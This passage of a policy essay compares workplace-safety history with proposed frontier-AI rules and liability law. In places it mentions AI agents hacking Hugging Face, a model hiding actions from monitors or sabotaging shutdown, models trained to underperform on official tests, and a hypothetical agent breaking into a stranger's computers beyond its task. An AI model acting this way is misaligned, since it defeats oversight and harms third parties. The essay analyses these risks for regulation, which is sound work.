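A fixed schedule of benefits can also lose value to inflation. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, benefits rose more slowly than prices in the 1960s while accidents increased, and many people concluded that the system was failing. Congress created OSHA in 1970. The fall in the real value of benefits may have contributed to the accidents, but Aldrich also blames the economic boom, because factories become more dangerous when they are busy and hire many new workers.

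Employers have continued to pay far more in workers' compensation premiums than in safety fines. The Bet On It blog post *What's Keeping American Workers Safe?* cites Viscusi's figures of $26 billion in premiums in 2001 and $149 million in OSHA penalties in 2002. It concludes that workplaces would be about as safe if the government ignored workplace safety. The totals cannot support that conclusion, because a premium encourages care only to the extent that it falls when a firm becomes safer, and inspections reduce injuries even though the fines are small.

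### Insurance and rules in Germany

Crawford says he does not know how Europe's results compared with America's. Germany combined no-fault insurance with safety rules. Under the 1884 law, firms in each industry had to join a mutual insurance association, which paid for accidents and charged its members. A permanently disabled worker received two-thirds of his earnings, and a widow received a fifth of her husband's, plus 15 per cent for each child. The associations could also write safety rules, send inspectors and fine their members.

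Guinnane and Streb (2012), in *Incentives that Saved Lives*, show that the insurance gave individual firms little reason to prevent accidents. Each association gave every type of workplace a risk level and then charged each firm

total accident costs × (the firm's wages × its risk level) ÷ (the sum of wages × risk level for all firms).

A firm with a tenth of the total paid 5,000 marks towards accident costs of 50,000, whatever had happened in its own factory. Another accident there costing 1,000 marks raised its bill by only 100. In the accident model, if Firm B shared its costs equally with nine similar firms, it would pay 19.6 for an accident instead of 196 and spend 3.4 on care instead of 13.

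A firm that improved its safety also had to wait for a lower charge. The associations revised their risk levels only every few years, and from 1896 the national regulator made them use accident records going back to the start of the system. The law let them adjust a firm's charge to reflect its own accident record, but they rarely did, partly because they feared complaints from members.

The regulator pushed the associations to divide their members into more classes, so that each firm's costs would depend more on its own accidents. One association for smelters and rolling mills put gun drillers in the same class as non-iron smelters, although the drillers' accidents cost more than twice as much. The association rejected a proposal for 26 classes in 1899 and used seven until 1910, when it adopted 33.

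The regulator also relied increasingly on rules, such as requirements to cover drive belts. Between 1900 and 1914, the share of insurance contributions that the associations spent on writing and enforcing rules nearly doubled. Fines were tiny, at about 51 marks per million marks of wages in 1913, while insurance contributions usually came to about 16,000.

Deaths fell slowly, and serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The reported accident rate more than doubled between the 1880s and 1914, to 9.7 per thousand workers, but the increase was in minor accidents, for which the figures are least reliable.

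Guinnane and Streb estimate that 10 per cent more risk classes reduced deaths by 7.9 per cent and serious accidents by 12.2 per cent, and that spending 10 per cent more on enforcement reduced deaths by 1.5 per cent and serious accidents by 1.8 per cent. The estimates for risk classes rest on weaker statistical methods and are suspiciously large. The average number of classes almost quadrupled between 1885 and 1914, so if the estimate held over the whole range, deaths would have fallen by about two-thirds. The direction of the results is more believable than their size. In *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*, the published version of the study, Guinnane and Streb (2015) conclude that using both the rules and the price incentives more consistently would have reduced accidents sooner.

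Germany's experience shows that making an industry pay for its accidents is not enough if each firm can pass most of its own costs on to the others. Rules were useful partly because they applied to each factory directly. This doesn't settle whether rules or prices are better in general.

### The harms that suited this price

American workers' compensation worked best in large factories, which had enough accidents to learn from. At the manufacturing rates above, a factory with 1,000 workers would have about 130 compensated injuries a year. Its engineers could soon see which machines injured workers and whether a new guard helped, and its insurer could adjust the premium without waiting for a rare disaster.

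The injuries were also visible and easy to trace. A lost hand was obvious, and a dead worker's family had to show only that the accident had happened at work. Applying the same system to a slow disease like asbestosis would have been much harder, because the worker might have changed employers several times before falling ill.

The fixed schedule capped each payment, so insurers could estimate a year's costs in advance and keep enough money to pay them. New Jersey's $3,000 limit for a death left families with much of the loss, but it also made them more likely to receive what the law promised. By 1920, commercial insurers were collecting $114 million a year in workers' compensation premiums, and 17 states had set up their own insurance funds.

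Coal mine explosions were a different kind of risk, because one explosion could kill dozens of miners. Aldrich attributes the decline in explosions to technology from the federal Bureau of Mines, which did research but had no power to regulate. In 1940 six explosions killed 276 miners, and the next year the federal government began inspecting mines.

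## Rules, design mandates and bans for frontier AI

Lawmakers who want to control frontier AI are trying to write the rules before a disaster comparable to the explosions that preceded federal mine inspections. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion.

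One of the smaller warnings came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

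People who want early rules argue that some possible harms would be irreversible and that models improve faster than legislatures can respond. American factories became safer through lessons from a steady stream of injuries, most of them nonfatal, but if an AI system helped someone release a pandemic virus, there might be no chance to apply the lessons afterward. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants frontier models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aircraft and drugs are, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

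The main laws and proposals use every kind of command-and-control rule.

| Measure | Instrument | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Ban | National authorities | In force since February 2025 |
| Export-control order against two Anthropic models | Halt | US Commerce Department | Began June 12, 2026; models restored July 1 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban and pause | A new federal department | Bill in Congress |
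| FRONTIER Act | Halt power, disclosure, audits | Commerce Department, attorneys general | Bill in Congress, under revision |
| AEGIS Act | Halt power, disclosure, outside reviews | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Anthropic's private draft |
| California SB 1047 | Design mandate and safety plans | State attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Design mandate and halt power | Department of Homeland Security | Bill in Congress |
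| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Process and disclosure | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Process and disclosure | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Process and disclosure | State attorney general | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and outside audits | Illinois authorities | Enacted |

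### Orders to stop

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans particular uses of AI, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce the bans, officials have to find out what somebody is doing with an AI system, which is much easier than finding out what the system could do. The bans have little to do with disasters, and they set no limit on how powerful a model a developer may train.

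On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. A presidential order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Congress did not write export law to judge whether an AI model is safe, so developers have little way of knowing in advance what will satisfy the department.

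Two proposals would replace this improvised power with a defined one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The AEGIS Act is a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
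| Source of the danger | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Release or use |

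The bills specify nearly the same amounts of harm, so they differ mainly in who has to be convinced and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary view of the danger, without warning the developer if there is no time. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. With one exception, no court can intervene until the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

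Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge before it could halt anything. This would protect developers from mistaken or political orders, an obvious interest for Anthropic, which lost two models to the department in June. But it could also delay the response to a danger. Both proposals would prevent officials from using export controls to address catastrophic risk. Baker Botts report that the draft bars other federal agencies from suspending a model, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER power as the only one that federal officials could use on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

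Neither proposal specifies how likely the harm must be. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a day to its users and developer, so stopping it for 45 days costs $450 million. If the feared incident would do $1 billion of damage, the order is worth its cost only when the chance of that incident in those 45 days is above 45 per cent. If the damage would be $100 billion, a chance of 0.45 per cent is enough. The Secretary therefore needs a rough idea of both the probability and the size of the harm, but the bill requires only a written finding that an imminent catastrophic risk exists, with supporting facts and reasons. It does not require the Secretary to compare that risk with the model's benefits.

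### The superintelligence ban

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

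The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

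Much of the bill's reach comes from a second definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the bill would outlaw models that people already use. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

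Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill could still block such benefits if the most useful systems have a trait it lists. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the ban, names medical advances, faster research and lower costs for families among the benefits at risk. A narrower list would put fewer of these benefits at risk. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. Reason points out that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

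Officials enforcing the ban would have to know what a system could do, including what it could do inside the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in the research itself. Officials would have to decide whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. A developer could also comply on paper by dividing research work among several systems, none of which shows the banned trait alone, or by training a model to do badly on the official test. The ban's wording on easy modification closes part of this loophole for superintelligence itself, if officials can tell what an easy modification would unlock.

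Banning the white phosphorus match cost little because the harm was severe, every producer could use a substitute, and the law covered the whole market. A superintelligence ban meets the first condition if the sponsors are right about the danger. Less capable AI is a partial substitute, and its value as one depends on how much of it the precursor list would remove. The ban would not cover the whole market for now, since an American law can't stop a foreign laboratory. The bill would have the government seek international agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a domestic pause without one.

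Making the ban permanent needs a separate defence. The earlier example of irreversible harm weighed benefits of 200 against a possible loss of 1,000, and the best choice was a year's pause for research. A permanent ban would be worth zero, so it would be better than allowing the activity immediately only if the chance of disaster were above one in five.

Supporters can reply that human extinction would be a far greater loss than the 1,000 in that example, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh decades of benefits. This is a strong reason to stop now, but a pause would do that too. A permanent ban would protect people more than a pause only if no research could ever make superintelligence safe enough, or if a government would end a pause too soon. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer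 to the case for a long pause.

### A required off switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first prominent design mandate for frontier AI. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security by concentrating on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

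The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced in July, revives the idea nationally. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down. After an incident, the department could order any of these steps or a milder one. A company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime.

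An inspector can check that a model has an off switch without estimating how dangerous the model is, just as one can check a locomotive's wire hood without estimating how dangerous the engine is. Requiring the switch would probably cost little, even if the risk turned out to be small, because a company that runs its model on servers it owns or rents can usually turn the model off already. A mistaken order to use the switch could do far more harm, particularly if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on the model. The bill directs officials to consider that danger and whether to require ways to move such users to a backup system or an earlier version.

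A developer could meet the requirement and still be unable to stop a dangerous model. A switch controls only the copies on the developer's own systems, so it does nothing about stolen weights or weights the company has published for anyone to download. A switch might also fail when the company first needs it. The bill provides for an audit after a government-ordered shutdown but doesn't require drills beforehand, though the department could add them to its rule. Firms would also have little official guidance at first, since the department's voluntary standards for shutting a model down are due 90 days after the mandatory rule.

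Under the bill's text, the department can issue an order only after it determines that an incident has occurred. This trigger is narrower than the sponsors' description in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which describes a power over AI that can cause catastrophic harm. Some incidents involve actual harm, such as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. Others are warning signs, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with an instruction to shut down.

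Warnings count only if they happen outside structured testing. If a developer's own tests showed that its model sabotaged shutdown commands, the department could not use that result to order a halt. The exclusion is sensible in that companies would look less hard for faults if they could lose the product by finding one. But it means the safest source of evidence can't trigger a halt. The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its list of reportable incidents excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but nothing in the required finding stops the Secretary from relying on test results.

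The penalties may be too small for the largest companies. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model, after running costs, would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. Its compliance would then depend on the threat of a court order, and the bill does let the Attorney General sue. The FRONTIER Act would set lower fines for defying a halt, at $10 million per violation per day, but would add criminal liability for wilful violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

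### Plans, reports and audits

Most of the rules in force require developers to assess their own models and report what they find. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also require it to withdraw a model.

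California's SB 53 requires less than the bill Newsom vetoed a year before signing it. A developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits.

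SB 53 requires very little knowledge from the state. The developer decides what to test and when a result is bad enough to delay a release, and officials check whether it kept its promises. This approach suits a technology that companies understand better than officials do, but it also makes ambitious promises risky. A developer that promises ten safety tests and carries out nine has broken the law, even though it has done more testing than a developer that complied by promising five and carrying them all out. The easiest way to comply is therefore to make few promises and word them vaguely.

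Publishing safety plans discourages developers from writing weak ones, since customers, journalists and rival developers can all read them. The fine adds little pressure because it is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. If the rule turns out to be unnecessary, the main harms will be wasted staff time and some delay. The greater danger is that people will take the existence of a plan as proof of safety.

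Checking whether a company follows its own plan does not fix a weak plan. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum contents for every plan, and an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check each year that the company followed it. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their protections were adequate. The bill defines adequate protections as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

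This is the right test in principle, and it is close to the one economists apply to a ban, but nobody has reliable figures for the probability that a given model contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the policy paper behind the AEGIS draft, itself describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. Two assessors could apply sound methods to the same model and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

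The assessor also has mixed incentives. It has a reason to be accommodating because the developer hires it. But the department could revoke the assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The assessor would also have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main penalty they would face for carelessness.

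### Computing power and revenue as stand-ins for risk

Almost all these measures decide whom to cover by computing power, money or both.

| Measure | Computing used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties and halts | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
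| FRONTIER Act, plans and audits | Same | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors | Same | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |

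Quartz (2026) reports the figures in the last row. Even where the figures match, the details differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over scope and definitions have often held up legislation.

Computing power is a useful trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, it is hard to hide, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But Newsom's objection applies to any fixed threshold, and it grows stronger over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing required every year. Three years later, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the FRONTIER Act.

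Cheaper chips let more companies exceed the training threshold with models that have become ordinary. A regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models that fall below it, and raise it to exempt ordinary ones. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department only to raise it, which spares ordinary models but lets more dangerous ones escape regulation. Europe treats its threshold as a presumption. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a less heavily trained model that it considers just as capable, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. This approach requires more judgement from officials, but the rule stays useful for longer.

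Counting the operations also raises problems. The FRONTIER Act includes the original training when a company modifies an existing model, so a start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a free model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could become responsible for a frontier model. But if a company trains a small model from scratch on a large model's answers, the large model's computing does not, on a plain reading, count towards the small one's total. An emergency order against the large model would cover small models trained this way afterwards, but the ordinary reporting duties might not.

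Revenue is a worse guide to danger because it mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply. Suppose a laboratory has spent $12 billion over three years, sells nothing, and uses its best model only for its own research. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt that model, but the laboratory would not have to publish a safety plan or undergo an audit, because it has no revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory. Anthropic's June thresholds would, because they require either high revenue or high spending, rather than both. The catastrophic risks in these bills include a model escaping from its developer, so a test that ignores unsold models leaves out some of the cases that most need covering.

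### Small developers and the lobbying over the rules

Revenue thresholds address the common criticism that regulation protects large companies from new competitors. If plans, tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent. Exempting small developers removes this disadvantage until they reach the threshold. The criticism is more persuasive against approval before release, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, because a newcomer with one product is less able to wait for an agency's decision.

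Large developers have also helped shape the rules. Liccardo told a conference in September that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both the large AI companies and safety advocates. Agreement between such groups is weak evidence that a rule is good. Eastern coal mines and environmental groups once agreed on scrubbers, which led to an expensive mandate. The AI companies may support disclosure and auditing because these cost them little. Anthropic's June framework listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Baker Botts, the halt power in its later draft covers only the other three.

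Another reason the companies want a federal law is to avoid a different one in each state. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties for catastrophic risk, a provision its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A single rule suits a product that developers sell nationwide, but if Congress chose a weak rule, or set a threshold that soon went out of date, no state could correct it.

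That part of the bill may not survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and adding disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

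## Liability law and liability bills for frontier AI

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on rules like these. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

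Their argument depends on existing law making somebody pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that it always does. He warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that current law might hold nobody liable. He has also proposed damages that reflect uninsurable risks.

### A stranger's losses

Suppose a haulage company buys an AI agent and asks it to plan cheaper routes. The agent finds a frozen-food wholesaler's password exposed online, breaks into the wholesaler's computers to read delivery schedules, and crashes the computers. The wholesaler has never dealt with the haulage company or the agent's developer. It loses $200,000 of food when its freezers switch off and $550,000 in orders while its sales system is down, and it spends $50,000 restoring deleted records.

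The haulier can't avoid liability by blaming the agent. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that American law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

But the haulier doesn't automatically owe damages for everything its agent does. If a human employee had caused the same damage on the job, the haulier would usually have to pay even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. A program cannot commit a legal wrong, so the wholesaler has to show that the haulier itself was careless, perhaps by giving the agent more access than it needed. A haulier that followed the developer's instructions would probably owe nothing.

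That leaves the developer, which the wholesaler could sue on several grounds.

| Claim against the developer | What the wholesaler must prove | Losses it might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the damage | Food, perhaps records |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, and a defect in it caused the damage | Food, perhaps records |
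| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even when everyone is careful | Food, perhaps records |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer intentionally broke into the computers | All three |

A negligence claim has four parts: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, in *Panel*). The developer has a duty to avoid foreseeable physical damage, so the wholesaler can claim for the food. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. With few exceptions, there is no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses, so the wholesaler probably can't recover the $550,000 in lost orders, its largest loss.

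To prove carelessness, the wholesaler needs to find out how the developer trained, tested and monitored the agent. It can demand the developer's records once the lawsuit is under way, but it will also need experts to interpret them. It must then show that a reasonable precaution, such as a filter to block break-ins, would have prevented the damage.

Product liability could spare the wholesaler some of this work if the agent is a product, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design, so the claim would be close to negligence. Other states treat a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and an agent that hacks a stranger's freezers would seem to be defective by that standard.

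The rule for abnormally dangerous activities makes people who use explosives pay for the harm they cause, however careful they are. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common usage. More than a billion people use AI, so a court could easily find that deploying an agent is in common usage. The wholesaler might do better by arguing that the dangerous activity is training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. It would still have to show that the risk stays high even when those companies take reasonable care.

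The federal hacking law covers losses of at least $5,000, including revenue lost while a computer is out of service. But it requires intentional access without authorisation, and neither company knew what the agent was doing.

The wholesaler can therefore realistically claim $200,000 of its $800,000 loss. If the developer was careless and the wholesaler had an even chance of proving it, the developer would expect to pay $100,000, or an eighth of the harm. In the accident model, Firm B obeyed a negligence standard only if it expected to pay at least a quarter of the harm for breaking the standard.

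Contracts can reduce the developer's share further. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. The wholesaler never agreed to those terms, so they don't prevent it from suing the developer, but they help the developer pass the cost to the haulier. If hauliers could tell which agents were safe, they would pay less for dangerous ones, and the developer would still have a reason to make its agents safer. But few hauliers can judge that, and some could not pay the damages.

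### The case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks courts should keep negligence as the main rule and extend it, while many legal scholars want to replace it with a stricter rule.

Part of his argument is that negligence covers more accidents than product liability does. Negligence applies to any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. Product liability depends on somebody selling or distributing a product, so it would miss many accidents with models that are used internally, stolen or given away. That gap already matters, because OpenAI attributed most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it used only internally.

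He also worries that strict liability would drive out models whose benefits go mostly to other people. Suppose a model that finds security flaws saves the public $50 million in prevented attacks, helps criminals do $10 million of damage, and earns its developer $5 million after costs. If the developer had to pay for the criminals' damage, it would withdraw the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $45 million. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable precautions could keep selling it.

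The same rule would let the developer keep selling the model if the criminals did $60 million of damage, unless a court found that releasing it was itself unreasonable. To decide that, the court would have to estimate the model's total benefits and harms. Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for agents that reasonable care cannot make safe.

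Ramakrishnan proposes two changes for cases like the wholesaler's. The first would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do, such as hacking or fraud, and this duty would extend to financial losses. The second would let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without expert evidence. The first change alone would let the wholesaler claim its whole $800,000. If the claim had a 50% chance of success, the developer would expect to pay half the harm, which is enough to make Firm B take proper care.

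The second change matters most for smaller claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" because the evidence is inside the laboratories. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs in the most shocking cases will usually find enough evidence, but that the cost of finding it will lower their settlements and deter some from suing. He seems closer to the truth when someone has died, because the damages can pay for experts, but a business that has lost $20,000 may face a nearly impossible burden.

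Neither change would fix a problem that Ramakrishnan considers more serious, which is that a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence plaintiffs can use to show it knew about the danger. Lawsuits can therefore discourage the research and disclosure that officials depend on, so he wants regulation as well.

### The lawsuits so far

Most of the early cases concern a company's own users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed her product liability and negligence claims to go forward. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

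The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. Seven more suits against the company followed on one day that November. Bexis (2025), a lawyer who writes about product liability, noted in December that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot company was liable for such harm.

Two cases are closer to the wholesaler's, because the victims were not the AI's users. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI over the death of a woman whose son killed her, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman says that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She is suing only the company and does not identify the users who typed the prompts (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). Her claims include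 defective design, negligence and public nuisance. If she wins, developers will have a reason to guard against harm that their customers cause deliberately.

The attacks by OpenAI's agents have led to another kind of lawsuit, in which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the claim and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

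Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. Such an order would be a conditional ban imposed by a judge.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union once planned to rely more on liability. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation under each country's negligence law. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of loss those laws recognise. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider effort to reduce regulation.

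The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products even if customers use them over the internet, which settles a question that American courts have left open. Makers are liable for defects whether or not they were careless, and a missing security update can count as a defect.

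The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, including one in the AI Act, that is meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

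If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link too. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would work similarly in America, but only in negligence cases.

Makers are still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. It could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer whose model behaves in a way that no researcher had foreseen would probably use it.

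The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for business, as well as purely financial loss. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) therefore places software that businesses sell only to other businesses largely outside the regime. If the same agent had switched off a family's freezer, the family could claim for the spoiled food and would probably benefit from the presumption about obvious malfunctions. The wholesaler would have to rely on national negligence law, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given it.

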